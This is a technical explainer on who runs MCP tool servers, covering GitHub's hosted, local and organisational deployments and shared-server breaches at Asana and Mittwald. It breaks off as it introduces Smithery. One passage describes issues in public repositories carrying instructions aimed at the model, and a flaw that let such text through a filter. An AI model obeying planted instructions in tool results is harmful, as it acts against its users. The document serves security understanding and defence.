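# Who runs an AI tool server: vendor-hosted, self-hosted and local deployment compared

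## Tool servers, the parties around them and the meaning of operator

A tool server is a program that lets an AI model read data and take actions in another system, such as a bug tracker, a database or a company's accounts. A language model on its own only generates output. The tool server turns some of that output into a query or a change in the other system, then sends back the result. The common standard for tool servers is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and donated in late 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software development kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release post.

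The company whose service the tools reach can run one copy of a tool server for all its customers, a business can run a copy for its staff, and one person can run a copy on a laptop. Even when the code is the same, these arrangements differ in who holds the credentials, who can change the tools, who can shut them off and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* uses "server" to mean the program, wherever it runs, so the term covers a process on a laptop as well as one in a data centre.

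### One request, from question to answer

Suppose a small-business owner keeps her books in an online accounting service and has connected an AI product to a tool server for that service. She types "which of my invoices are overdue?" into the product. The product is the host application, which can be ChatGPT, Claude or one of many code editors. An AI vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model behind it. The accounting company is the service vendor. The host application contains a small component, which MCP calls a client, for each connected server, so an editor connected to two tool servers has two clients.

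Before the model can use a tool it needs to know that the tool exists. The client sends the tool server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. A definition for an invented invoice tool, in the format that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "list_invoices",
  "description": "List invoices by payment status and due date",
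  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "status": { "type": "string" },
      "due_before": { "type": "string" }
    }
  }
}
```

The host application collects the tool definitions from every connected server and gives them to the model together with the owner's question. The name and description are the only information the model has about a tool, so whoever writes them influences when the model calls it. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions allow, so a bookkeeper with read-only access might never see a tool for deleting invoices. Each tool list includes a hint about how long it stays fresh (five minutes in the documentation's example), but some host applications keep a stored copy for much longer.

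Next the model produces a tool call that names the tool, `list_invoices`, and fills in its arguments, with "unpaid" as the status and today's date as `due_before`. The host application can pause here and show the owner what it is about to send. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call, so the maker of the host application decides whether and when to ask.

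The client then sends the call to the tool server. The server checks the arguments and queries the accounting service through that service's ordinary programming interface, a step MCP does not govern. It returns the answer as a tool result, which can contain plain text, structured data or both. If the model wrote the date in a format the server rejects, the server returns a result flagged as an error, with an explanation, and the model can try again. If the owner has two companies in the same account, the server can reply that it needs more input. The host application then asks her which company she means and repeats the call with her answer.

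Finally, the host application passes the tool result to the model, which writes a reply listing the three overdue invoices. By then the AI vendor has received the tool definitions, the call and the result, because its model processed all of them. This is true wherever the tool server runs.

The US National Security Agency traces much the same route with a travel-planning assistant in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). It calls the server the "orchestrator" that matches requests to tools, which overstates the server's part in the invoice example, where the model had already picked the tool by name. Whoever runs a tool server determines what happens when a call arrives, but can influence whether one arrives only indirectly, through the tool definitions.

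### stdio and Streamable HTTP

MCP has two standard ways to connect a client to a server. Both carry the same messages, written in JSON-RPC, a text format for requests and replies.

With stdio (short for "standard input and output"), the host application starts the tool server as a child process on the same machine. The two programs exchange lines of text through the channels that every operating system gives a new process. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that when the client has finished, it closes the server's input, waits for the server to exit, and kills the process if it does not. If the server crashes, the client should restart it. Quitting the host application therefore normally stops the tool server too, and the user may not have known it was a separate program.

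With Streamable HTTP, the tool server is an independent process that listens at a web address, such as `https://example.com/mcp`, and each client message is a separate web request. One server can handle many clients, and it runs whether or not any are connected.

A tool server's address or launch command shows how messages travel, but not who runs the server. The MCP documentation pairs stdio with local servers and HTTP with remote ones, but this is only a convention. An HTTP server can run on the user's own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) says that HTTP servers "running locally" should accept connections only from the same computer, since otherwise a hostile website could use the visitor's browser to reach them. A business can also put an HTTP server on its internal network, where no outsider can call it. A stdio server runs as a child process of the host application,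 so if the host runs on a company's machine in a data centre, the server does too.

The July 2026 revision of MCP made HTTP servers much easier to run on many machines. Until then, a client opened each connection with a handshake, and the server could issue a session identifier that the client had to repeat with every later request. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, traces the design to MCP's first use, in which a single desktop application connected to a single local process and a lasting connection made sense. It made much less sense for a service with dozens of machines, because either the machine that had opened the session had to receive all the client's later requests or every machine needed access to a shared store of sessions.

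Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists the removal of the handshake and the protocol-level session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it, and an ordinary load balancer can send requests to the copies in turn.

Servers can still keep information between calls. A tool that drafts an invoice over several steps returns an identifier for the draft, and the model includes that identifier in its next call. The draft has to be stored where all the machines can reach it, so some tools still need shared storage after the revision. The server must also check on every call that the caller owns the draft, or anyone who guessed the identifier could open another customer's draft. The revision benefits parties that serve many people at once, but matters little for a stdio server with a single user.

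### Access tokens and OAuth sign-in

The accounting service provides invoices only to programs that have permission. A program usually proves this with an access token, a string of characters that lets it act in a service with a user's or an organisation's permissions. OAuth is the standard procedure for obtaining a token without giving the program a password. Most people know it from the screens where they can allow an app to access their account.

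In the flow that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes, the client first calls the tool server without a token. The server refuses the request and directs the client to the authorization server that issues its tokens. The client opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser, where the user signs in and approves access. The browser then returns a short-lived code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token and attaches that token to every later request. The token can be limited to certain "scopes", such as reading files but not writing them. It is a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it.

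A tool server must accept only tokens issued for it and must not pass them on to anyone else. If the tool server and the accounting service are separate systems, the host application therefore needs one credential to call the server, and the server needs another to call the service. Different parties may hold these credentials, and the authorization server may belong to yet another party. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts the authorization server separately from the user, the host, the clients, the servers and the services behind them, and points out that trust among them may cross organisational boundaries.

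The specification also makes all of this optional. Servers connected over stdio should skip the OAuth procedure and take their credentials from the environment, which often means a key someone has pasted into a settings file. In May 2026 the NSA complained that the core specification did not require tokens to expire or be replaced regularly. A copied token can therefore keep working for as long as its issuer allows.

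### Three deployments

A shared vendor server is a single tool server that the service vendor runs for many customers over the internet. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, runs one on its own platform. The customer installs nothing and signs in through OAuth, but she relies on the service vendor to keep her data separate from that of every other customer who uses the same process.

A self-hosted server is run by an organisation for its members on infrastructure it controls, either its own hardware or rented cloud capacity. The organisation decides who may connect and when to update the server, and it has to install the updates itself.

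A local server runs on an individual's computer, and the host application usually starts it. The standard example is a server that gives the model access to files on the disk. According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client unless something confines it, so on most personal computers it can read nearly everything its user can. A local server can still send data elsewhere. An invoice server on the owner's laptop would query the accounting service over the internet, just as a remote one would.

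The same tool server can be deployed in more than one of these arrangements, and GitHub's is available in all three. Other arrangements are also possible, because a company can run a shared server for a service that somebody else owns.

Other writers classify deployments differently. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose MCP guidance has contributors from Anthropic, Amazon, IBM and others, sorts them by how many customers share a server.

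The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) distinguishes all-local deployments, single-tenant servers and multi-tenant servers. Tenancy is a good guide to the risk of data leaking from one customer to another, but it does not determine who runs the server. A single-tenant server may belong to the organisation that uses it or to a supplier that runs it on the organisation's behalf.

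Much of the apparent conflict between the NSA's advice and the Coalition for Secure AI's probably comes from different uses of the word "local". The NSA advises organisations to deploy and maintain MCP servers "locally" when possible, but it also suggests enrolling them in a registry for internal use, which sounds like a self-hosted server rather than a program on each employee's laptop. The coalition considers all-local deployment appropriate for development and personal use, and warns that it may not provide enough isolation for sensitive data or many users. It also recommends servers hosted directly by the service provider over those run by third parties, but does not claim that they are better than an organisation's own.

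### Four questions behind one word

"Server operator" here means the party that runs the tool server's process and can stop, configure or replace it. This definition is too narrow when something goes wrong, because people then expect an "operator" to have several powers that one party may not hold together, and four questions distinguish those powers.

The party that runs the process is the one whose machine or rented account the program runs on. It can observe every call and result that passes through. More than one party can share this role. For example, Manufact, one of the companies quoted in the Model Context Protocol release post, hosts thousands of MCP servers on its cloud.

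Controlling a tool server's code means writing the next version and deciding when it takes effect. On a shared vendor server, the service vendor does both, and customers get the new version without installing anything. With a local server, the author may be a stranger who published a package, while the user, or an automatic update she has forgotten about, determines which version starts.

The host application may keep a token for the tool server, and the tool server may keep a separate key for the service. When the host application runs in the AI vendor's cloud, its token is stored there too.

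A party that can end access cannot always stop the tool server's process. A customer who disconnects from a shared server ends only her own access, and the server keeps running for everyone else. A service vendor cannot stop a process on a customer's laptop, but it can refuse the credentials that the process presents.

The table gives typical answers for the invoice example. Particular products will depart from them.

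| Arrangement | Runs the process | Controls the code | Holds the credentials | Can stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The business owner writes a server and runs it on her laptop | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| She installs a stranger's package as a local server | Owner | Package publisher; owner may choose the version | Owner | Owner |
| A company runs the service vendor's published code for its staff | Company | Service vendor; company chooses the version | Company or each employee | Company |
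| The service vendor runs a shared vendor server | Service vendor | Service vendor | Host application, for each user | Service vendor |

In the first row, one person has all four roles. In the second row, the package publisher's only role is controlling the code, but a new version could do anything that the owner's credentials and laptop permit, and the owner would still be the server operator.

The Coalition for Secure AI proposes a similar breakdown, based on where a server's code comes from, where it executes and what it can reach. The first two factors closely match the questions about code and process. The third differs from the question of whose credentials give the server access, and the breakdown doesn't cover the power to stop a server.

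Anthropic's usage documents use "operator" for a business that builds a product on Anthropic's model, whereas the Model Context Protocol security guidance uses the term "MCP server operators" for the people who run tool servers. A bookkeeping firm that builds an assistant on Claude and connects it to the accounting company's shared server is an operator in Anthropic's sense, but the accounting company is the server operator.

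## One codebase run three ways: GitHub's tool server

GitHub is a Microsoft-owned platform where developers store code and track work on it. Its tool server lets a model search the code, propose changes to it, and read or open issues, which are tickets for bugs and tasks. GitHub publishes the server's code under the MIT licence, so anyone may run or alter it, and GitHub also runs a copy for its customers. Readers can therefore compare the three deployments while the service, the tools and most of the code stay the same.

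### How much of the code is the same

On the repository's page about the hosted server, GitHub explains that it uses the public code as a library, meaning a component of a larger program, and connects it to its own infrastructure with code from an internal repository. Customers can therefore read the code that fetches a security alert, but not the code that logs the request for it. When GitHub launched the hosted copy in mid-2025, it wrote that the copy "runs the same code as the local OSS version today" (OSS means open-source software), a claim that now needs qualifying because of the internal code. GitHub promises to update the hosted copy regularly, so it may lag behind the public code for a while.

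The hosted copy also has tools that the public code lacks. In the README for version 1.4.0, from June 2026, GitHub (2026) lists these as a tool that hands a programming task to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, tools for reading Copilot Spaces, and a search of GitHub's support documentation. In its user documentation, GitHub describes the whole `copilot` group of tools as available only on the hosted server, but the README lists some of that group, such as the tool for assigning an issue to Copilot, as part of the public code. The README is probably the better guide to what a user downloads, since it belongs to a particular version of that code.

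When the hosted server left preview in September 2025, GitHub announced that it would check tool call inputs for secrets, such as passwords and keys, and block any it found. The check covered public repositories at first, and users could bypass it.

People who run the public code themselves can replace any tool's description without editing code, by putting a small file next to the program. The description influences when the model calls the tool.

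### What the example request needs

Suppose a developer asks an AI product to "list critical security alerts and open an issue for each" in one repository with three such alerts. These are code scanning alerts, which point to likely vulnerabilities in the project's own code. GitHub uses almost the same prompt in a tutorial on the hosted server, but for Dependabot alerts, which warn that a project depends on a vulnerable package.

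The model needs two tools, neither of which is hosted-only. `list_code_scanning_alerts` takes the repository's owner and name and can filter by severity, and `issue_write` creates an issue. The model makes four calls, one to list the alerts and one to create an issue for each of the three alerts.

With the default settings the request fails in every deployment. GitHub groups the tools into toolsets and switches on only five of them by default, which cover the user's own context, repositories, issues, pull requests (proposed code changes) and users. The developer has to add the `code_security` toolset. On the hosted server, she does this with a header that the host application sends with each request:

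```json
{
  "type": "http",
  "url": "https://api.githubcopilot.com/mcp/",
  "headers": { "X-MCP-Toolsets": "issues,code_security" }
}
```

On her own laptop, she passes the same list to the program when it starts:

```
docker run -i --rm \
  -e GITHUB_PERSONAL_ACCESS_TOKEN \
  -e GITHUB_TOOLSETS="issues,code_security" \
  ghcr.io/github/github-mcp-server
```

Her credential must also allow reading the alerts and writing the issues. GitHub's broad `repo` scope covers both, while the narrower `security_events` scope covers only the alerts.

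The effect of a missing permission depends on the type of credential. A personal access token is a key that a user creates on GitHub's website and gives to a program. GitHub has an older "classic" type, with broad scopes, and a "fine-grained" type that the user can limit to particular repositories and actions. GitHub (2026) announced in January 2026 that the server checks a classic token's scopes at startup and hides the tools they do not permit, so the model has no indication that alerts are available. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, so the model tries the call and GitHub refuses it. A developer who signs in to the hosted server through OAuth gets a prompt to grant the missing scope.

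### On GitHub's machines

The developer gives her editor the hosted server's address and signs in to GitHub in her browser, and the editor receives and stores an access token. GitHub warns in its guide for makers of host applications that the hosted server "does not provide Authentication services", so each application has to obtain the token itself. To do that, the application's maker must first register the application with GitHub. If the maker hasn't, the developer can paste in a personal access token instead, but then she has a long-lived key to look after even though GitHub runs the server.

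When the developer sends her request, the editor forwards the model's first tool call to GitHub with her token attached. A process on GitHub's infrastructure receives the call, fetches the critical alerts her account is allowed to see, and returns them to the editor, which passes them to the model. The model then writes three issues, and the editor sends a call to create each one. The issues appear under the developer's name because the token is hers.

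GitHub keeps the server's logs. In a July 2026 post about the new version of MCP, GitHub (2026) said it reads some values from each request for logging and secret scanning. It used to unpack the body of every request to find them, but the new protocol puts them in headers. GitHub also removed its session database, which it previously had to read on every call. Neither change required any action from customers.

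### On the developer's laptop

Developers usually run the server locally with Docker, a program that runs software in containers, each with its own files. The host application starts the container with the command shown above and exchanges messages with it over stdio. Unlike the usual local server, the container can access only the files and settings that the command passes to it. A developer without Docker can compile the program and run it directly, but loses that protection.

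The server on the laptop sends GitHub the same queries as the hosted one, over the internet and through GitHub's ordinary API. GitHub can record those queries, but it does not receive the MCP messages between the host application and the server. If the host application or the server logs those messages, the log is on the laptop.

Until mid-2026, the local server needed a personal access token. The README recommends storing it in an environment variable or a settings file that only the user can read, keeping it out of the project's shared code, and replacing it periodically. But according to the README, some host applications, such as the code editor Windsurf, require the token itself in the configuration file.

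Local sign-in has since become easier. A June 2026 code change, *feat(oauth): wire stdio OAuth 2.1 login into the server (2/4)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026), lets the local server obtain an OAuth token at the first tool call and refresh it for the rest of the session. A companion proposal by the same contributor, *docs(oauth): stdio OAuth login guide + OAuth-first install config (4/4)*, made OAuth login the default for github.com and the personal access token optional. If the user supplies one anyway, the server uses it. According to GitHub's July post, the local server now offers browser login.

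The developer is responsible for updates, which are easy to forget with Docker. The command in the README doesn't specify a version, so Docker downloads the newest image the first time and normally reuses it after that. A developer who never pulls a new image can run the same version for months.

### On an organisation's server

An organisation can run the same program as a web service for its staff. GitHub announced this HTTP mode in January 2026, and its *Streamable HTTP Server* describes the set-up. An administrator starts the program with the word `http` instead of `stdio`, puts it behind the organisation's own web address, and has it publish a notice that directs host applications to GitHub's sign-in page. The developer's editor then connects to that web address, and can use her GitHub sign-in if she is already signed in there.

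Her tool calls now go to a machine that her employer controls. The server takes her GitHub token from each request and uses it to query GitHub, so she sees only the alerts her account can access, and the three issues appear under her name. Her employer can log all its staff's tool calls in one place, which it can't do under either of the other arrangements. Its administrators decide when to update the server.

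The drawback is that every user's GitHub token passes through the organisation's server, a practice GitHub calls "token forwarding", so a person who controls that server could copy the tokens. Token forwarding also appears to conflict with the MCP rule that a tool server must not pass on the tokens it receives. It matters less on GitHub's own machines, because GitHub issued the tokens and also runs the server.

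The January announcement also included a fallback in which the server uses a personal access token from its own settings if a request arrives without one. A misconfigured editor could then list alerts that its user has no right to see, and GitHub would attribute the three issues to the owner of the stored token. An organisation that wants its records to show who did what would do better not to set that token.

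*Private GitHub MCP Server* describes a company running GitHub's official code on rented Amazon machines that are reachable only through its private network. Employees sign in through Okta, a service that manages staff accounts. An Okta sign-in identifies the employee but gives no access to GitHub, so an arrangement like this also needs GitHub credentials, either one per user or a shared one.

### GitHub's comparison, checked against the current code

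In a tutorial written before the hosted server's general release, GitHub compares the hosted server with a local Docker server on four points and favours the hosted one on all four. It recommends staying with the local server for anyone who needs an air-gapped environment, meaning one with no connection to outside networks.

On upgrades the tutorial is still right. GitHub patches the hosted server, and users of the Docker image have to fetch new versions themselves.

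The tutorial also contrasts OAuth sign-in on the hosted server with personal access tokens on the local one, but both servers now accept both kinds of credential. OAuth tokens have the advantage that GitHub issues them for short periods and renews them automatically, while a copied personal access token works until it expires or someone revokes it.

Anthropic's Claude Desktop reverses the tutorial's pairing for organisations that use it with a model running on another company's infrastructure. Connecting to GitHub's hosted server requires a personal access token, which an administrator can have a small program fetch for each user. The desktop application also includes a local copy of GitHub's server. Users of that copy sign in by typing a short code on GitHub's website, and the application stores the resulting token encrypted on the device. Anthropic recommends the local copy to administrators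 who would otherwise put one token on every machine. How a user signs in therefore depends at least as much on the host application and its settings as on who runs the server.

According to the tutorial, the local server is available only on the user's own machine, while the hosted one is available from any editor. The difference is now smaller for organisations, which can use HTTP mode to offer their own copy of the server to every editor on their network.

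GitHub's local and hosted servers both offer write tools by default, and both can be made read-only. On the local server, this takes only the `--read-only` option or an environment variable, with no change to the program. GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* lists the read-only setting for both servers and notes that it overrides every other setting, including a direct request for a particular write tool. The tutorial is therefore wrong, at least today, to say that the local server has "full write access unless you customise the binary" (the compiled program) and to present a read-only switch as an advantage of hosting.

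In read-only mode, the model in the example could list the three alerts but would have no tool for opening the issues. The tutorial also notes that VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, does not ask for permission before using read-only tools, so the developer would no longer see a prompt before each call.

Read-only mode protects against a model's mistakes better than against a determined user. It is set in a header or the web address on the hosted server, and in the launch command on a laptop, so anyone who can edit the configuration can remove it. A token without write permission is a firmer limit because GitHub enforces it whichever server uses the token. The two work well together, and Anthropic's documentation advises administrators not to rely on the scope alone, since the default `repo` scope includes writing.

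The advice about air-gapped sites is correct but incomplete. A local server can work without an internet connection only if both GitHub and the model run inside the closed network. Customers can run GitHub there using GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of the platform that they install on their own machines.

### Does hosting expose more data to GitHub?

GitHub already stores the code, the alerts and the issues. The developer's local server requests alerts from GitHub and sends it the full text of any issue it opens, so moving the server to GitHub's machines gives the company little extra data. If an unrelated company ran the server, it would be a new party with access to private code. A local server can add the risk of a stored key to the developer's repositories.

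I find this argument convincing for the example request, though hosting does show GitHub a little more. GitHub can see which tools the model calls and when, as well as the resulting queries. The hosted-only search of support documentation sends more, because its tool definition includes an instruction for the model to send "the latest raw unedited user message". That message may include things that have nothing to do with the developer's repositories. This toolset is off by default.

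Local OAuth sign-in has weakened the argument about stored keys. A developer running the server locally can now sign in through a browser instead of keeping a personal access token on the laptop, while anyone who uses the hosted server with such a token still has to store it somewhere. The hosted server is safer in this respect only if the alternative is a long-lived key in a settings file. That was the normal local set-up until mid-2026 and is probably still common, since existing configurations continue to work.

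Employers can restrict both methods. According to GitHub, personal access tokens are off by default for Enterprise Managed Users, whose accounts the employer creates and controls, until an administrator turns them on. Organisations can also limit which applications may use OAuth. GitHub recommends the hosted server for most users and the local one for people who want to customise it or have particular security requirements.

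### Choosing a version, and customers who cannot use the hosted server

Customers of the hosted server cannot choose which version they use. In January 2026, GitHub replaced its project management tools with a smaller set of three, which roughly halved the text the model has to read about them. Most users probably welcomed the change, but a company that had tested its instructions against the old tools could not keep them on the hosted server. A company running its own copy could test the new version before switching. Some host applications keep a frozen tool list that delays such changes, but the code behind the tools can still change. Hosted customers can use GitHub's Insiders mode to get experimental features early, but GitHub offers no equivalent way to stay on an old version.

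Operators who choose which version of the server to run must also replace faulty versions themselves. In June 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), which describes a flaw in GitHub's code that affected servers in HTTP mode with "lockdown mode" switched on. Lockdown mode hides text in public repositories that comes from people without permission to change the code, because a stranger can write an issue that contains instructions meant for the model. To decide whose text to hide, the server checks with GitHub who has that permission. The faulty versions made those checks for every user with the credentials of whoever had connected first.

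According to GitHub's advisory, reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529*, the server could reach the wrong decision and let a stranger's text through to the model if the first user's view of a repository differed from a later user's. If the first user's token expired, the checks failed for everyone until someone restarted the server.

The same code was harmless on a laptop, where the first user is also the only one. An organisation with a shared copy had to learn of the flaw and install version 1.1.2 or later. The advisory lists GitHub's own managed endpoint as an example of a service that uses this configuration, so the hosted server may have had the flaw too. If it did, GitHub could fix it for all customers at once. For an organisation without staff to follow such notices, this is a better reason to use the hosted server than any in GitHub's comparison.

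Customers who run GitHub Enterprise Server can use only the "local" version of the tool server, according to GitHub's enterprise documentation. The case for hosting does not apply to them anyway, because GitHub does not hold their repositories. A hosted server would need access to their networks and would give GitHub access to code they had chosen to keep in-house. Customers of GitHub's cloud service with data residency, who choose the region where GitHub stores their data, can use either version.

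"Local" here means only that GitHub does not run the server. In GitHub's *Streamable HTTP Server for GHES (oauth)*, a discussion on the project's site, a user asked for one central tool server in front of an Enterprise Server installation and was told that HTTP mode would provide it. An Enterprise Server customer can therefore give each developer a container or run one copy for everyone. Browser sign-in takes more work than on github.com because the customer has to register its own application with the installation.

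### The four operator questions for GitHub's server

The answers below assume repositories on github.com.

| Deployment | Runs the process | Controls the code | Holds the credentials | Can stop the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's hosted server | GitHub | GitHub, including the internal part | Host application, for each user | GitHub |
| Container on a developer's laptop | Developer | GitHub publishes it; developer chooses the version and may edit it | Developer, as a stored token, or the server itself after a browser sign-in | Developer |
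| HTTP server for an organisation's staff | Organisation | GitHub publishes it; organisation chooses the version and may edit it | Host application, for each user; the organisation too, if it stores a fallback token | Organisation |

The copy inside Claude Desktop does not fit neatly into any row. It runs on the employee's computer, but Anthropic packages it with the application and so presumably decides the version. The employer decides whether it appears and whether it has write tools.

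GitHub can cut off all three deployments by refusing their tokens. With GitHub Enterprise Server, only the customer's administrators can do this, and they run both the tool server and the service behind it.

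## Failures of shared servers: Asana, Mittwald and Smithery

GitHub's hosted server handles requests from many customers and keeps them separate by acting on each request only with the token that came with it. Engineers call this tenant isolation, where a tenant is one customer of a shared system. A server on a laptop needs little isolation because it normally holds one person's credentials and serves one person's host application. On a shared server, only the operator's code keeps customers separate, and it has to do so on every request to every tool.

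Three failures of shared servers have become public in some detail. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, found a bug that could show one customer's data to another. In the same month security researchers found a way into thousands of tool servers that the company Smithery hosted for other people. In autumn 2026 an attacker got into 56 customer projects through the tool server of Mittwald, a German web host.

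### How a missing check exposes another customer

Suppose the accounting company's shared server has two customers, a florist and a plumber. The florist's assistant is drafting an invoice over several calls, and the server has given the draft the identifier 1042. The Model Context Protocol security guidance calls such an identifier a state handle.

The plumber's host application then sends a call with the argument 1042. His token is valid, so a server that checks only for a valid token accepts the call. If the server opens draft 1042 without checking who owns it, he can read the florist's invoice, and a tool for editing drafts would let him change it. Numbers issued in sequence are easy to guess, and his model could also send the wrong number by accident.

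The guidance recommends storing the draft under the user's identity and the handle together:

```
drafts["1042"]            any caller who sends 1042 gets the draft
drafts["florist:1042"]    only a caller verified as the florist gets it
```

The server must take the first half of that key from the verified token, never from anything the client supplies, because a caller could supply "florist" as well as "1042". When the plumber sends 1042, the server looks up `plumber:1042` and finds nothing. Random handles that expire also help, but only by making guessing harder.

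Sign-in can also go wrong when a tool server connects users to another company's service. The service's sign-in page may treat the tool server as a single application, no matter which host application the user came from. Once a user approves it, her browser may store the approval, and the page may skip the approval step next time. An attacker who registers his own application with the tool server and gets her to click a link can then obtain access in her name. The guidance therefore requires such a server to get each user's consent for each host application before sending her to the service.

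A server can also inherit a fault from the software it is built on, even if its operator writes every check correctly. *MCP-SDK* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes five flaws that the MCP project disclosed in its official TypeScript library on 20 October 2026. One of them, rated high-severity, could deliver a reply meant for one client to a different client. Another caused servers to accept tokens issued for other services, so a token stolen from a less careful company might have worked on them. None of the flaws affected servers that use only stdio.

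### Asana: a month in which customers could see each other's data

Asana ran the tool server for its own service. It released the server on 1 May 2025 to customers who opted in, so that they could work with their Asana data from other companies' AI products. On 4 June it discovered a bug that, according to its notice to customers, could have exposed "certain information from your Asana domain to other Asana MCP users". UpGuard (2025), a security company that analysed the notice, judged that the bug had probably been there since the first release, which would mean it was live for 34 days.

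Asana attributed the bug to its own code and ruled out an attack, but did not disclose the coding error. Lyons, who covered the incident for *The Register*, asked the company about the bug and how many customers it affected, and got no answer to either question. The bug broke tenant isolation, but outsiders can't tell whether the cause was a missing ownership check or something else, such as a cache of recent responses accidentally shared between customers.

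The data at risk included task details, project metadata, team information, comments and uploaded files, according to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025). The exposure was limited by the permissions of the person who had connected an AI product, so an administrator who connected one put much more at risk than a temporary employee did. This suggests that if one project manager at a company had used the tool server, another customer might have seen what she could see, but not the rest of the company's account.

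Asana later said that about 1,000 customers were affected. CCStartup's *Asana bug in AI feature may have exposed data to other users* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article, reports that more than 130,000 companies use the product, so the figure is less than one per cent of them. Asana notified every customer with at least one user of the tool server, so the figure probably counts all customers whose data could have been exposed. It is unknown how many had data that a stranger actually saw.

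The evidence shows only that Asana's platform could have leaked data for a month, although TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* said that it had. UpGuard and Lyons both reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's information. This is less reassuring than it would be after an attempted break-in, because an ordinary user could have received a stranger's data in a reply without trying to, and might not have recognised it.

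Asana says it took the server offline as soon as it found the bug, but its status notices did not mention the bug for eleven days. The notices, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), described the shutdown on 5 June only as "maintenance" and first mentioned a bug on the evening of 16 June. Asana wrote to affected customers the same day.

The server came back on 17 June. Asana had reset every connection, so each customer had to reconnect by hand. Asana said this gave customers control over when to return. The reset also ensured that no connection from before the fix survived.

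Customers could do little about the rest, though they could ask Asana for logs and a list of their employees who had used the server. Asana also asked them to check the data they had obtained through the server and delete anything that belonged to someone else, so part of the clean-up depended on other customers' honesty. A company running its own copy of a tool server would already have had the logs.

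Only Asana could stop the server. Customers could have disconnected from it at any time, but had no reason to before they learned of the bug. Asana now lets administrators on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans block individual AI products from the server.

### Mittwald: stolen session tokens and 56 projects

Mittwald is a German company that hosts websites, mainly for web agencies that build and maintain them for clients. Its tool server let customers connect an AI assistant to mStudio, the control panel for their hosting. Like Asana, Mittwald ran the tool server for its own service.

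The tools also covered administration of the account itself. The page *Review Account Sessions and Security* in mittwald's developer documentation provides a ready-made prompt that tells an assistant to fetch the account's details, list its active login sessions and point out suspicious ones.

Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published an incident report in German on 7 November 2026, and the company added a list of questions and answers. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives the fullest English account of both. The attacker first tested a flaw in the tool server on 21 October. From 23 October the attacker used the platform like an ordinary customer, registering test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October the attacker opened another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. On 4 November, after the attacker had been inside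 for eight days, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour in one of its systems, traced it to the tool server and switched the server off.

Anyone can sign up with a web host, and this attacker did so more than once. A shared server's isolation therefore has to withstand people who sign up to break it, as well as accidents like Asana's. A company's internal server is open only to its staff, so far fewer potential attackers have an account.

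The attacker used the flaw to read session tokens, which keep a customer logged in after the password check. Each token opened mStudio with that customer's rights, including access to every project the customer could reach. Mittwald reported that the attacker had read no passwords, but a thief with a session token doesn't need one. David points out that two-factor authentication, in which the user confirms a login with a second device or code, doesn't help either, because the customer has already completed that step before the token exists.

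Mittwald stated that the incident affected only customers who had used the tool server. This is presumably true of the stolen tokens, but a hosting project can have several users. If an agency employee had connected an assistant, the employee's token also gave access to the websites of the agency's clients, who may never have heard of the tool server. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the company told affected customers to inform all other users of their projects and gave agencies template letters to send to their clients.

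The advice also indicates what the attacker could have done. Mittwald told anyone who had used the tool server since 27 October to assume a compromise, change their mStudio password, and delete unknown API keys and project tokens. It asked them to look especially for SSH users they had not created. SSH lets users control a web server by typed commands, and an extra SSH user would have given the attacker a way back in after the stolen token stopped working. Customers also had to replace any passwords for databases, mail accounts and outside services stored in their projects. Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data, and told affected customers individually whether the attacker had retrieved files, databases or mailboxes.

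Switching off the tool server closed the attacker's way in, but the stolen tokens still worked directly in mStudio. Mittwald revoked all tokens and, as a precaution, blocked API keys. On 5 November it locked every project with traces of the attacker and disabled mStudio logins and SSH, which it restored two days later. Hosted websites stayed online, except those in the locked projects. The company also brought in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities.

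Mittwald examined 56 compromised projects, scanned its systems repeatedly and found no others. The figure counts projects in which the attacker left traces, so the number of customers whose tokens the attacker read could be higher or lower.

The flaw remains unexplained. Martin (2026) reports in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that it may have been in Mittwald's own code or in an open-source MCP library. The attacker's first test came one day after the MCP project disclosed the five flaws in its TypeScript library, but the timing alone does not prove a connection. Mittwald had promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November but had not published it by 13 November.

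Meyer also believes that the attacker used AI tools, because the logs show only seconds between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script would leave the same pattern, and the stolen tokens would have given it the same access. Martin reports that Mittwald did not immediately respond when asked to distinguish AI use from a script.

On the night of 11–12 November, attackers struck again through a flaw in the company's website. Mittwald took the site offline, shut down mStudio and SSH for a second time, and reported no sign of access to internal systems. Customers got mStudio and SSH back on 13 November, but the tool server stayed off, and Mittwald pointed them to its command-line program instead.

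### Smithery: a host that is neither service vendor nor user

Asana and Mittwald ran tool servers for their own services. Smithery runs a registry, a directory where people look for tool servers, and hosts many of the servers listed there. GitGuardian, the security company that found the flaw, calls this a hybrid approach in its report *Breaking MCP Server Hosting*, because Smithery hosts remote servers that people would otherwise have to run themselves.

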